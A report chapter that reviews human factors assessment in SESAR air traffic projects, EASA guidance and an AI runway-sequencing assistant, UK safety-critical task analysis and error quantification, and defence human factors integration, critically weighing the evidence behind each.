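The report has 22 more entries like this one. The assessors closed 13 of the 23 and left 10 open, including all six on the division of work between controller and machine. The assessors close an entry when they have answered its question sufficiently or see no need for more work on it, which leaves room for judgement. The two entries on whether workload is acceptable cite the same finding, that workload fell in two of the simulations, but one is closed and the other is open. The entry on shift patterns is closed even though the controllers' answers showed no clear trend.

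The early choice of claims can also go wrong. At the start, the team found no change in training needs and left out the training branch. But the only formal requirement the assessment produced was for training, and controllers in one simulation said they had not had enough training to judge the tools properly. Restoring the branch at that point would have been sensible.

It is unclear how much outside scrutiny the report received. The list of reviewers from outside the project is empty, and 7 of the 13 organisations that approved the report did so by "silent approval", which presumably means they did not object.

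### Did projects use the process?

According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), people on many early projects thought they had dealt with human performance once they had arranged to measure workload in a simulation. The team that supported the assessment process estimated that about 10% of projects used a suitable process at the beginning and nearly 80% at the end. It thought that personal coaching had helped most, along with stricter reviews that projects could not pass without an assessment.

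These figures are rough, and they come from the people whose job was to increase them. The team also sometimes did a project's assessment itself so that the project could pass its review. This may have improved the assessment, but it is weak evidence that the project had learned to do one.

Biede, of Airbus, and Pelchen-Medwed, then at EUROCONTROL, looked more closely at the process. They knew of no earlier study that had systematically evaluated how well a human factors process worked in the design of complex systems. They reviewed the plans, logs and reports available at the end of SESAR's first phase, along with a shared spreadsheet that tracked use of the process. They grouped the work by "operational focus area", a set of related improvements such as remote control towers or airport safety alerts.

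The process applied to 21 of the 32 focus areas, and 13 of those used it. Reasons for not using it included a shortage of suitable staff, late guidance, and the difficulty of bringing an outsider into a project already under way. In some of the other eight areas, operational or validation specialists did the human factors analysis instead. In a few cases, nobody could access the documents any more.

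Biede and Pelchen-Medwed found 24 separate assessments within the 13 areas. Human factors specialists were continuously involved in 84% of them, though a project typically had only about two specialists among six partner organisations. Many assessments covered a single exercise rather than the whole concept. This matters when a change affects both pilots and controllers, because a specialist who looks only at the control room may miss a problem that starts in the cockpit.

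The study also measured how many issues and recommendations the projects had closed. The percentages are averages across sub-units (the projects within a focus area), and the issue counts include expected benefits.

| Maturity | Issues closed (range) | Sub-units | Recommendations closed (range) | Sub-units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 20% (0–90%) | 6 | 0% | 5 |
| V3 | 30% (0–64%) | 9 | 24% (0–53%) | 4 |

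Biede and Pelchen-Medwed found that, contrary to their expectations, projects had not closed most issues by the end of V3. At least one V3 sub-unit had closed none. They questioned whether the concepts were always as mature as the projects declared.

The 30% is an average of the sub-units' percentages, so it can differ from the share of all V3 issues that SESAR resolved. If one sub-unit closed 6 of its 10 issues and another closed none of its 200, the average would be 30%, but only 6 of the 210 issues, or about 3%, would be closed. The real share could be higher or lower than the average, depending on which sub-units had the most issues. The figure for recommendations comes from only four sub-units, so a single unusual one could shift it a lot.

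A low closure rate can also result from careful work, because a specialist who finds more problems has more to close. The number of issues per sub-unit ranged from 4 to 278, partly because some specialists analysed the concept in depth and others kept to generalities. The percentages count an awkward menu the same as a missed conflict, and different assessors may have meant different things by "closed". The conflict tools report suggests that even one team may not apply the word consistently.

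The study is therefore fairly good evidence that projects could reach the end of V3 with most of their listed human performance issues unresolved. It cannot show whether the process improved controllers' performance, because few of the concepts had reached service and the study did not compare the projects with similar ones that had not used the process.

Biede and Pelchen-Medwed thought it might be acceptable to continue towards deployment with many issues open, provided that each site assessed the system locally and resolved the issues that mattered. That is a lot to require, since in several of EGHD's case studies, described in the previous section, providers discovered the problem only after installation.

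They concluded that projects had applied the process effectively "to the extent possible", which seems generous when 8 of the 21 relevant areas had not applied it. They also warned that projects might use it only to show that they met requirements, without producing good content. In 2017 SESAR had no system for reviewing that content against common criteria. When projects must write an assessment to pass a review, more of them write one, but they also have a reason to do only the minimum needed to pass.

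### EASA's objectives for AI tools

The same questions now arise for AI tools in aviation, and some of the same people are working on them. By August 2025 Pelchen-Medwed was presenting human factors for AI on behalf of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), according to an event agenda (EASA, 2025).

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the AI proposes or selects solutions while the person directs or supervises the AI. At Level 3, the person steps in only when the AI requests it, or no person is involved.

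EASA's initial guidance includes numbered human factors objectives for developers. For example, the system should tolerate users' errors and present its explanations clearly and unambiguously. Developers should also decide when to show an explanation, based on the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. These objectives mostly describe the system. Users could still accept bad advice from a system that meets all three, so developers also need evidence of how people use it.

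EASA has proposed turning guidance of this kind into formal specifications in NPA 2025-07, a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its publication date as 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and was open for comment for three months, as the news site Unmanned Airspace reported. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

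In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 to other aviation authorities as a proposal, together with a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. For now, a developer can use the human factors objectives to plan a design, but the details will probably change.

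### An AI assistant for a single runway

Research projects often leave certification until late, when changing a design is expensive. *HUCAN* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) describes a SESAR project that tries to consider certification from the start of design. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) sets out the resulting method and applies it to an AI tool for air traffic controllers.

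The framework covers ten areas, including safety, human factors, responsibility and liability. Assessors work through a cycle of seven steps. They set the scope and criteria, describe the people and equipment, list the conditions that could vary, and use these to build critical scenarios. They then assess each area, look at the results together, and improve the assessment wherever it is too uncertain. Each area gets a rating of acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence fits more than one rating, the assessors show all that fit, which makes clear the uncertainty that a single middle rating would hide.

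The tool, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, came from the HAIKU research project. It suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante in Spain. A machine learning model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and a conventional optimisation program works out the order. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, so they have yet to show that it works on real traffic in unusual winds.

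When the assistant changes the order, the affected entries blink on the controller's screen with a short explanation, for example that an aircraft is approaching too fast. The controller accepts the change by acting on it and rejects it by clearing the aircraft in a different order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen.

Stroeve and colleagues build one of their critical scenarios around this. An arriving aircraft is first in the order and a departing aircraft second. The assistant calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and swaps them, but the controller is distracted by something near the runway and does not notice. She looks back at the screen, hesitates, and clears the departure for take-off, following the order now on the screen. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to abandon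 the landing. If the predicted landing time was also wrong, the margin is even smaller.

The team examined the tool in several ways, including a one-day workshop where controllers and human factors specialists worked through possible failures using prompts such as "not done" and "other than". They considered a false alarm more serious than a missed alarm, because controllers would still be doing their own job if the tool gave no alarm, while a false alarm could lead them into a dangerous sequence. They recommended testing whether controllers could spot the tool's errors.

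Eight tower controllers then used the assistant, one at a time, in a full training simulator with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They liked the explanations and saw the tool as an extra safety net, but some found it too cautious, and they wanted changes in the order to stand out more. Opinions from eight people are useful for improving a screen but are not enough to estimate how often a controller would miss a change.

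After these trials, the assessors rated safety and human factors somewhere between tolerable and acceptable. At the earlier design stage, they had not ruled out "unacceptable" for either. Responsibility and liability could still be unacceptable, partly because a controller who follows bad advice might be held liable for the result.

The safety rating looks premature, because nobody had yet tested whether controllers notice when the assistant is wrong. Stroeve and colleagues list undetected errors as a negative and uncertain factor, and propose a further simulation in which controllers are given wrong sequences. If runway safety depends on the controller catching bad advice, then catching it is a credited human action, and this simulation is the most important test. Until someone runs it, "unacceptable" should probably stay on the chart.

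The workshop on failures may have come before the simulation partly because it needed much less staff time. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that the workshop took seven people one day, while the simulation took eight people 90 days, including preparation. A project will naturally start with the workshop, and may run out of time before it can test its findings. In this case the developers had not finished. The assistant has not entered service at Alicante, and the assessors judged it not ready for testing in a working control tower.

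The framework excludes adaptive AI, which changes its own logic while in use, because the system would not stay as it was when assessors tested it. It also excludes generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Stroeve and colleagues have not studied generative AI and expect it to need additional methods. The Alicante assistant suggests an order for at most three aircraft on one runway, so assessors can write down what the controller will see after each kind of change and then test it. If an assistant wrote free text in answer to any question, assessors would first have to decide which of its possible answers to test people on.

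## Finding and analysing safety-critical tasks on UK hazardous sites

A task is safety-critical if human failure could start a major accident, make one worse, or let one continue. Filling a road tanker with petrol is an example, because a mistake could start a major accident. Testing a fire pump is another, because a mistake could leave the pump useless during a fire. British regulators expect companies that run refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms to find these tasks, work out how people could get them wrong, and reduce the risk. The usual method is safety-critical task analysis, which starts from a possible accident and identifies the tasks that could lead to it. These are often tasks that staff have been doing for years, whereas the air traffic methods examine how a planned change will affect people.

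### What the law requires

On land, the main law is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The sites with the largest quantities must produce a safety report. HSE's *Human Factors Delivery Guide* (2016) sets out for inspectors the general duty on companies to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. In a training webinar, Moon quotes official guidance on the regulations, which adds that if those measures rely on people, human factors should get "the same rigour as technical and engineering measures".

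Henderson and Hunter (2018) write in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)* that a site has to identify its critical tasks, find where people could fail at them, and review the conditions that make failure more likely. They are consultants with more than ten years' experience of this work at COMAH sites.

Offshore, a company's safety case must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and evaluated the risks. *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (HSE, 2021) explains that the evaluation should include an analysis of safety-critical tasks. This follows from Principle 8 of HSE's assessment principles for offshore safety cases, under which companies should consider people both as a key part of safe operation and as a possible cause of accidents. Companies should look for human performance problems systematically, and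 in more depth where failure would have worse consequences. If a company has not analysed a task that HSE considers safety-critical, inspectors can take enforcement action.

Companies then have to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. *Critical task analysis* (2026), from Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, defines this as showing, with reasoned and supported arguments, that the company could not reasonably adopt any other practicable option to reduce the risk further. The company therefore has to consider other options and explain why it rejected them.

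The explanation is usually a group judgement. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), the industry's standard handbook, reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for rare cases where a measure is very expensive but might reduce the risk a lot. In one example, a site decides against moving an alarm indicator to make it easier to see, because the move would be costly and the control room staff think they can see it well enough. The site will reconsider if it upgrades the panel. This may be reasonable, but people who have used a panel for years are not the best judges of whether a newcomer would notice the alarm.

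### Listing the tasks and deciding which come first

For example, at a depot where drivers fill their own tankers with petrol, the safety report identifies overfilling a tanker as a possible cause of a major accident, since the petrol could spill and ignite. The team lists the tasks that could cause this or limit the damage, such as loading the tanker, testing the device that cuts off the flow when a compartment is full, and responding to a spill. The site should deal separately with injuries such as a trapped finger.

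Written procedures are a useful source of tasks, but HSE does not accept them as the only source. Henderson and Hunter point out that many control room responses to alarms have no procedure, and the Energy Institute finds that teams tend to overlook maintenance, especially when specialist contractors do it. The team also has to define each task at a sensible level of detail. "Open valve" is too narrow, because the mistake may have happened earlier, when somebody went to the wrong tank, and "supervision" is too vague to analyse.

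The lists can be very long. The Energy Institute mentions a company with 60 process units that began with 14,000 tasks and cut them to 1,400. A site that stored and distributed liquefied petroleum gas had only 12. Most sites therefore need a way to decide which tasks to analyse first.

One scoring method in the handbook multiplies a hazard score by the sum of five human factors scores. Suppose the depot gives petrol 3 for flammability and a tanker load 2 for quantity, for an average of 2.5. It then scores the loading task like this:

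| Question | Score (0–3) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone recover from a mistake? | 2 | A planned check might catch it |
| How complex is the task? | 2 | It has several steps |
| How unfamiliar is it? | 1 | Drivers do it every week |
| Does it involve disabling safety systems? | 0 | No |
| Could the action itself release the hazard? | 3 | Yes, quite easily |

The total is 8, and 2.5 × 8 gives 20 out of a possible 45. If the team relies on the automatic cut-off to stop an overfill, the recovery score falls to 0 and the result to 15. But someone then has to test the cut-off, which makes that test a safety-critical task as well.

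Scores like these can mislead. Henderson and Hunter have seen tasks with no connection to a major accident score highly because they were complicated or important for production. They prefer to select tasks by their link to a major accident before scoring them. One North Sea company in the handbook found that starting a compressor scored highly even though it was largely automatic and well understood, so it also analysed some rarer tasks with lower scores. It listed about 80 procedures per platform and analysed about 10 tasks in detail. A team can overrule the scores if it records why, but it should not change them to get the order it wants, because a reviewer could no longer see what the team had decided.

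### Walking and talking through the task

The analyst now finds out how people really do the job. The best way is usually to walk through it on site with someone who does it and can explain each step. The Energy Institute reports that some practitioners prefer this to watching the real task, because they can ask questions without interrupting at a dangerous moment. They are also more likely to notice a stiff valve or a badly lit label on site than in an office.

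Asking staff to review the written procedure is a poor substitute. Henderson and Hunter report that someone typically reads the document in a quiet moment, makes one or two small corrections, and decides it is close enough. They have often found fundamental problems in tasks that had recently passed such a review. They blame the review process, in which one person works alone, discusses nothing, and has little reason to ask why the task works as it does.

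The team then divides the task into goals and smaller steps, a technique called hierarchical task analysis. For the tanker, the main steps might be to park, connect an earth lead to carry away static electricity, check what is left in each compartment, connect the loading arm, load the petrol, disconnect, and drive away. A "plan" sets out the order of the steps and any conditions, such as "do not start loading until the earth lead is connected". The team needs detail only where a mistake could contribute to a major accident. Parking in the wrong bay might only waste ten minutes, so the team does not need to break that step down further.

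At one site, observing the work revealed a problem that a procedure saying only "connect the hose" would not have revealed. The site handled drums of organic peroxide, which can explode. Workers had to fill each drum with nitrogen before pumping out the contents, to remove the air that could feed an explosion. The analysts saw that the site used both plastic and metal drums, which needed different adaptors for the nitrogen hose, and that confusion over the adaptors was distracting workers from the critical steps.

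### Finding failures and the conditions behind them

For each critical step, the team uses guidewords, short prompts for ways it could fail. An action might be too early, too late, incomplete, or correct but on the wrong object. A check might be missing, and a message might be wrong or unclear. The guidewords also cover deliberate rule-breaking. Henderson and Hunter find that a workshop goes better if the facilitator first asks people for the worst mistake they can imagine, then uses the guidewords to look for gaps. A group that starts with trivial steps may lose interest before it reaches the dangerous one.

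Next, the team looks for performance influencing factors, the conditions that make failure more or less likely. These can relate to the job (for example, time pressure or a confusing display), the person (fatigue) or the organisation (staffing). An analysis of tanker loading might include these entries. The first failure comes from an Energy Institute example, and the rest are illustrations.

| Step | Possible failure | What makes it more likely | What might catch it | A stronger control |
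|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check what is left in each compartment | Check omitted | Distractions, an out-of-date procedure | Automatic cut-off when full | A system that measures what is left and limits the load |
| Connect the earth lead | Action omitted | Hurry, an awkward clamp | A colleague may notice | Pump will not start without an earth connection |
| Connect the loading arm | Right action, wrong compartment | Poor labels, dim light | Driver may notice the flow | System identifies the compartment before releasing fuel |
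| Disconnect before leaving | Action omitted | Interruption, end of a long shift | Someone may shout | Brakes stay locked until the arm is back in its holder |

Suppose a compartment holds 7,000 litres and still contains 1,500. If the driver skips the check and orders 7,000, the last 1,500 litres will not fit, and only the cut-off prevents a spill.

The guideword "check omitted" doesn't explain why the driver missed the check. The driver might have forgotten it, wrongly believed that the previous delivery had emptied the compartment, or decided that the check was a waste of time. The remedy depends on the reason. According to the handbook, training can help with mistaken beliefs and rule-breaking but is unlikely to do much for slips and forgetting, for which reducing distractions works better. The reason hardly matters if a physical control makes the failure impossible.

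Some influencing factors are hard to assess when analysing a single task. When Henderson and Hunter ask about fatigue, workers may agree that they are tired but say it has nothing to do with the task. Henderson and Hunter suggest assessing fatigue, staffing and general workload across the site, and concentrating on factors such as labels and layout when analysing a task.

### Choosing controls and following them up

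HSE's order of preference for controls, as the Energy Institute gives it, is:

1. Remove the hazard.
2. Remove the human contribution, for example with a more reliable automatic system.
3. Prevent or limit the consequences of failure with additional barriers.
4. Ensure correct performance mechanically or electrically, for example with valves that open only in the right order.
5. Improve the performance influencing factors, including lighting, time, procedures and training.

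A petrol depot can't remove the petrol, but it could measure what is left in each compartment automatically, which would be a control of the second kind. The new sensor would need maintenance, which the team would also have to analyse. The handbook also advises companies not to rely on individuals' actions alone to control a major hazard. A safety case that relies on the driver's check should include something else that would prevent a spill if the driver forgot to check.

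The handbook's own tanker example is less ambitious. It proposes redesigning the procedure and loading bay to reduce distractions, observing how drivers behave, watching the bays on CCTV, and adding emergency stop buttons at both ends. These may all help, but none measures the fuel, so the driver's check matters as much as before. A reviewer should ask whether the team considered a stronger control and, if so, why they rejected it.

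At the peroxide site, the pump could not run until nitrogen had flowed for long enough, but the nitrogen might be flowing from a hose that nobody had attached to the drum. The team could not devise a reliable way to detect this. It recommended keeping the adaptors within easy reach, and the worker continued to sign a checklist confirming the connection. The analysis makes it clear that this is a weak control for a possible explosion.

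Every action then needs an owner and a deadline, and someone has to check that the change works. The Energy Institute recommends asking the people who do the task whether it does, as well as auditing the paperwork. It also suggests summarising the recommendations in the safety report, with proof that the site has acted on them. If these tasks are among the main causes of major accidents, it suggests including more of the analysis.

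### Putting a number on human failure

None of the steps so far requires a probability. HSE expects a qualitative analysis of the task, and any numbers a company adds should be based on it. The Energy Institute explains that quantifying human failure can take a lot of effort, handles deliberate rule-breaking poorly, and often involves very large uncertainties, partly because relevant data are scarce. The main result of the analysis is a better-designed task, and a team can identify problems such as an unreadable label without calculating how many errors they cause.

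Numbers are useful when the wider risk assessment has a numerical target, or when a company is comparing a person with an automatic system. One way to get them is HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique. The analyst chooses a general type of task, which has a base error rate, and then picks the conditions that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies:

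Human error probability = base rate × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Each multiplier = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

Suppose the driver's check has a base rate of 0.003, or 3 failures in 1,000. Two conditions apply, each with a maximum effect of 3. The driver is new, and the analyst applies that condition in full, so the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 1 + 1 = 3. Checking by other people is patchy, and the analyst applies 0.4 of that condition, so the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The adjusted failure rate is 0.003 × 3 × 1.8 = 0.0162, or about one missed check in 62 loadings. With 2,000 such loadings a year, the depot should expect about 32 missed checks. Most would do no harm, because the compartment would be empty or the cut-off would work.

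Three significant figures make 0.0162 look more precise than it is. If a second analyst thought that 0.9 of the checking condition applied, the answer would be 0.0252, over 50% higher. If that analyst also chose a type of task with a base rate ten times higher, it would be 0.252, or about one missed check in four. In comparison exercises, analysts have often given different probabilities for the same task, sometimes when using the same method. It is therefore better to treat 0.0162 as "around one in a hundred, perhaps much worse" and to check whether the safety argument still holds at the worst end of that range. HSE asks companies to account for this uncertainty and to adjust the figures for conditions on their own site.

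Combining the figures can introduce a larger error. Suppose a driver misses the check once in 100 loadings and misses a high-level alarm once in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 10,000 loadings. But a phone call that makes the driver forget the check could also make him miss the alarm. If he misses half of the alarms after missing the check, both failures happen once in 200 loadings, 50 times as often. The Energy Institute warns about this and advises analysts to look for failures that involve the same person, team, procedure or training.

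### How the work goes wrong

Task analysis takes time, and many companies fall behind. Petrie and Rosbrook (2015), in *Understanding Precursors to Major Accident Hazard Events Using Safety Critical Task Analysis*, describe a programme they helped to run at Total's St Fergus gas plant in Scotland. Staff found 131 activities involving safety-critical tasks and ranked 43 as high priority, 52 as medium and 36 as low. Total planned to analyse all of them over about four years, working around shutdowns and other commitments.

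Earlier attempts at Total relied on desk studies because the analysts could not get access to site staff. Petrie and Rosbrook judge that these studies largely failed to show how people did the work. The new programme involved every shift, and its on-site human factors engineer had worked at the plant for more than 30 years. It also cut the process from 24 days to 11, mainly by exchanging less material with outside consultants. In 2015 it was too early to say whether the programme had made the plant safer.

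Three HSE inspectors, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), report similar problems elsewhere. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, they write that offshore companies often identify too narrow a range of tasks, take too long over the detailed analysis, and lack the in-house expertise to keep it going. Consultants frequently run the programme as a separate project, so its findings may not reach the people who manage the platform's other safety measures. The inspectors give no figures for how common each problem is, but they have seen many more programmes than any one company has.

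HSE can also act before an accident happens. HSE's *Human factors* describes an improvement notice issued to the oil company Apache over its Forties Delta platform in the North Sea. HSE found that Apache had not taken appropriate measures to prevent an uncontrolled release of flammable substances during operation of the launcher for "pigs", devices that travel through a pipeline to clean or inspect it. Inspectors concluded that Apache had not fully considered human factors in its plans to prevent fire and explosion, and Apache did not appeal against the notice.

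Henderson and Hunter use a similar task, removing a pig from a pipeline, to explain why analysts should look at the whole job. Opening the chamber door is obviously critical, but it is safe only if someone has already isolated the chamber, released the pressure, cleared out the contents and confirmed that these steps worked. An analysis that covered only opening the door would miss most of the ways to cause a release.

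Even a finished analysis can lead to weak remedies. UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2023), a presentation from the UK pipeline operators' association, lists among the main challenges a tendency to choose training and procedures over engineered controls. A team can add a warning to a procedure within a week, while a new interlock needs money, design work and perhaps a shutdown.

NOPSEMA made a related point in January 2026, when it warned companies against blaming individuals and relying on training or discipline. It treats human error as something that can defeat safety measures, including procedures, training, supervision and permits. If a company responds to a forgotten check by adding a second check, the second can be forgotten too. NOPSEMA's example of a crane inspection includes better options, such as an engine mount designed to tolerate fitting errors. Unlike HSE, NOPSEMA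 asks companies to calculate the risk from each error, including its probability, though the paper is guidance and leaves the choice of method to them.

Bunn and colleagues think the most important gap is the lack of performance standards for human tasks. Offshore companies usually have a standard for each piece of safety equipment, such as how quickly a valve must close, and test the equipment against it, but few have an equivalent for the tasks people perform. For an operator who has ten minutes to close a valve before a tank overflows, the standard would set out who responds to the alarm, what competence they need, how soon they must start and finish, and what counts as success. Task analysis provides much of this information, but most companies have not used it to write the standard. The inspectors accept that HSE is partly responsible, because it has had no structured way to inspect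 for such standards. Norway's regulations do refer specifically to these human parts of a safety barrier, and inspectors there have found many of the same gaps.

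## Human factors requirements in defence acquisition

When a defence ministry buys a radio or an armoured vehicle, a company designs it to a contract. If the contract specifies the radio's range and weight but not how well soldiers should be able to use it, the company has little reason to pay for trials with soldiers. If the ministry asks for trials later, it may have to amend the contract and pay more, so the contract needs to include human factors work from the start. The buyer can also use the contract to set performance standards for human tasks, which HSE's inspectors found most offshore companies lacked.

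The British name for managing this work is human factors integration, and the American name is human systems integration.

### The British system

The Ministry of Defence and industry set up a working group on human factors in 1989, according to a history from INCOSE (2016), the systems engineering society. Two ministry documents now set out the system. *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), better known as Defence Standard 00-251, contains requirements for use in contracts with suppliers. *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) explains to ministry staff how to run the human factors integration process, which is compulsory for every acquisition project.

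JSP 912 divides human factors into five domains. Personnel covers how many people the system needs and what abilities they must have, and training covers how they learn to use and maintain it. Human factors engineering covers displays, controls, workspaces and the division of work between people and machines. System safety and health hazards includes accidents and gradual harm from noise or fumes. The organisational and social domain covers team structure and ways of working. A decision in one domain often affects another. For example, more automation may mean a smaller crew, and each remaining member may then need more training.

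Early in the project, the team studies the equipment it is replacing, including accident and near-miss records, and holds workshops to find problems with the new system. It records risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities in a register. For example, the team might assume that every user of a new radio can tell red from green. Each entry has a priority, an owner, a planned response and a status, so the register serves as an issue log without the extra columns that EUROCONTROL's table needs. Once there is a supplier, entries can be closed only if a joint working group agrees, which normally includes a user representative.

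| Stage | What the ministry should have or check |
|---|---|
| 1. User need | A first human factors plan, and people's needs written into the user requirements |
| 2. System requirements | The early analysis, the register, a description of the intended users, and requirements ready for bidders |
| 3. Tenders | Each bidder's human factors plan, and a statement of which requirements it will meet |
| 4. Detailed design | Results from the supplier's analyses, prototypes and user trials |
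| 5. Test and acceptance | Evidence against each requirement, and the effect of any shortfall |
| 6. In service | Feedback from users, maintainers and trainers, and the effects of later changes |

The contract includes two main kinds of human factors requirement. Process requirements set out the work the supplier must do, such as writing a plan. System requirements set out what the equipment and its users must achieve together. A supplier can meet every process requirement and still deliver a radio that soldiers can't use. The Ministry of Defence warns its staff that approving a supplier's plan does not mean accepting the product.

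### The American system

In the US, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95 sets the policy on human factors in defence acquisition. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also has a general directive under which planning for human systems integration starts early in a programme.

Buyers can use two standards when writing the contract. *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011), or MIL-STD-46855A, covers the contractor's human factors work in analysis, design and testing. The department last revalidated it in December 2020. SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) covers the wider subject and numbers each requirement so buyers can choose the ones a project needs. Buyers are meant to tailor both standards to the programme, so a reviewer should check which requirements the contract leaves out.

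The domains vary between the armed services. *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success* (Algarín, 2016) lists seven for the Army, a slightly different seven for the Navy and nine for the Air Force. For instance, the Navy and Air Force include habitability but the Army does not.

American programmes pass through three main decision points. At Milestone A, the department chooses a concept and commits money to developing the technology. At Milestone B, it awards development contracts, and at Milestone C, it starts limited production. Algarín cites an estimate that design decisions have fixed 70% of a system's lifetime cost by Milestone B. If the human factors requirements are not ready by then, the contractor may start designing without them.

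### Turning "easy to use" into a pass mark

Suppose an army wants a new field radio that is "easy to use". As with the amber conflict alert, this requirement is too vague to test.

The National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) suggests measuring how people perform with the current system, then setting minimum, realistic and ideal values for the new one. British projects set two values, a threshold that the system has to reach and an objective that the buyer would prefer. If 90% of signallers can switch the current radio to its reserve frequency within 20 seconds, the requirement for the new one might be:

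| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Users | Signallers who fit the description of the intended users and have completed the standard two-day course |
| Task | Switch to the reserve frequency after losing contact |
| Conditions | In darkness, wearing winter gloves, without help |
| Threshold | At least 90% succeed within 20 seconds on the first attempt |
| Objective | At least 95% succeed within 10 seconds on the first attempt |
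| Proof | A trial with 40 signallers, observed by the army |

In the trial, 37 of the 40 signallers (92.5%) succeed within 20 seconds, and 29 (72.5%) succeed within 10. The radio therefore meets the threshold but misses the objective. The army can accept it and then decide whether a faster control is worth paying for.

A test's users and conditions matter as much as its pass mark. If the supplier's engineers had tried the radio with bare hands in a bright room, all 40 might have succeeded, but the army would have learned little about whether signallers could use it at night.

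Even with a well-written requirement, a trial of only 40 people would pass a radio with a true success rate of 85% about one time in four. The threshold also allows one signaller in ten to fail. That failure rate may be fine for a routine change of frequency, but it is probably far too high if a safety case relies on the same action to stop an artillery strike on friendly troops. Whoever writes the safety case should therefore check the threshold before the contract is signed.

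Defence Standard 00-251 provides generic requirements as a starting point, but the Ministry of Defence says they will not be specific or measurable until a project adapts them. The US Air Force's *HSI Requirements Guide* contains sample requirements from approved programmes and better wording for terms that people often misunderstand.

### Human and technology readiness

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. A radio can reach a high level on this scale even if only engineers have operated it. In *The Development and Initial Evaluation of the Human Readiness Level Framework*, Phillips (2010) proposed a companion scale for how ready a system is for the people who will use it. The current version is an American standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, which also has nine levels.

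Suppose our radio is at technology level 7, because a prototype has worked in the field, but only at human level 3, because the team has written user requirements without yet testing a design against them. The gap matters because the electronics may be nearly final before anyone discovers that gloved fingers press two buttons at once. The project could bring the user trials forward or delay finalising the design of the radio's casing. It would be less concerning if both levels were 3, because the team could still change the buttons cheaply.

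The Ministry of Defence has its own nine-step scale of system readiness, which tracks human factors alongside subjects such as software and training. A project should have defined people's roles by step 2 and written the human factors requirements by step 4. At step 6 it tests the main parts in a simulated setting, and at step 8 it demonstrates the nearly finished system on a representative vehicle, ship or aircraft. Step 9 requires evidence from operational conditions.

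The human factors steps come from a self-assessment tool, so a project team could rate its own work too highly. A single number can also obscure gaps in testing. If signallers have tested the radio thoroughly but nobody has watched a technician repair it, a reviewer needs to know both.

### How requirements get lost

The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that many projects do not treat the user as part of the system. It requires each project to put someone in charge of human factors, but that person needs only an "awareness" level of knowledge, with support from a specialist. In the front-line command that defines the need, the role is usually a small part of one person's job. Such a person may find it hard to insist on a user trial when the project is short of time.

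Projects also trade requirements against each other. A project might accept a vehicle that only people within a certain range of body sizes can operate, perhaps because a larger cab would weigh too much. The ministry then expects the human factors lead to work with personnel staff to select suitable crews. This can be a sensible compromise, but any safety claim that the crew can reach the controls depends on personnel staff applying the size limit for as long as the vehicle is in service.

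The buyer of a finished product can do little to change its design. The ministry allows a shorter human factors process for such purchases, but advises projects to pay more attention to training and personnel. In *The Development and Validation of a Human Systems Integration (HSI) Program*, a report for Canada's defence department, Greenley, Scipione and colleagues (2008) found that finished products needed about as much human factors effort as new designs. The buyer still has to work out who will use the product, how to train them and which procedures to change. But it can test the real product before choosing a supplier, which is rarely possible with a new design.

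Some problems appear only in service. The ministry considers this inevitable because more people will use the equipment, sometimes in conditions the designers did not expect. By then the design is set, and the remedy is often a new procedure or more training.

### Does early work pay for itself?

Supporters of early human factors work often argue that it saves money. EGHD, the European air traffic expert group, repeats two of the best-known supporting figures in its 2022 paper but misstates both slightly in the summary.

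The first is a "payback" of 108% from a Canadian defence programme. The body of EGHD's paper gives 106%, as do Greenley and colleagues, who ran the programme. They applied human systems integration to 31 defence projects, but the payback figure covers only 12. Those 12 projects spent $3.331 million on it and saved $3.515 million while the work was under way. The 106% is the savings as a share of the spending, so the net gain was $184,000, or about 6%.

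The reported savings are based on observed data, but the examples given are savings on the human factors analysis itself. Teams shared results between domains instead of repeating the work, and new software made some of the analysis faster. This is decent evidence that an integrated programme costs less than a badly coordinated one. It doesn't show that doing human factors work costs less than doing none, because a project that did no analysis would have no analysis costs to reduce.

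Greenley and colleagues also report a payback of 4,000%, which includes at least $133 million of savings extrapolated over the equipment's lifetime. About $126 million of that comes from a single decision to reduce an armoured vehicle's crew from four to three. Without that decision, the payback would be roughly 300%. The analysis was valuable because it confirmed that three people could do the job, but the army might have cut the crew anyway. Greenley and colleagues recommend making the programme permanent, and most of them worked for the contractor that developed it.

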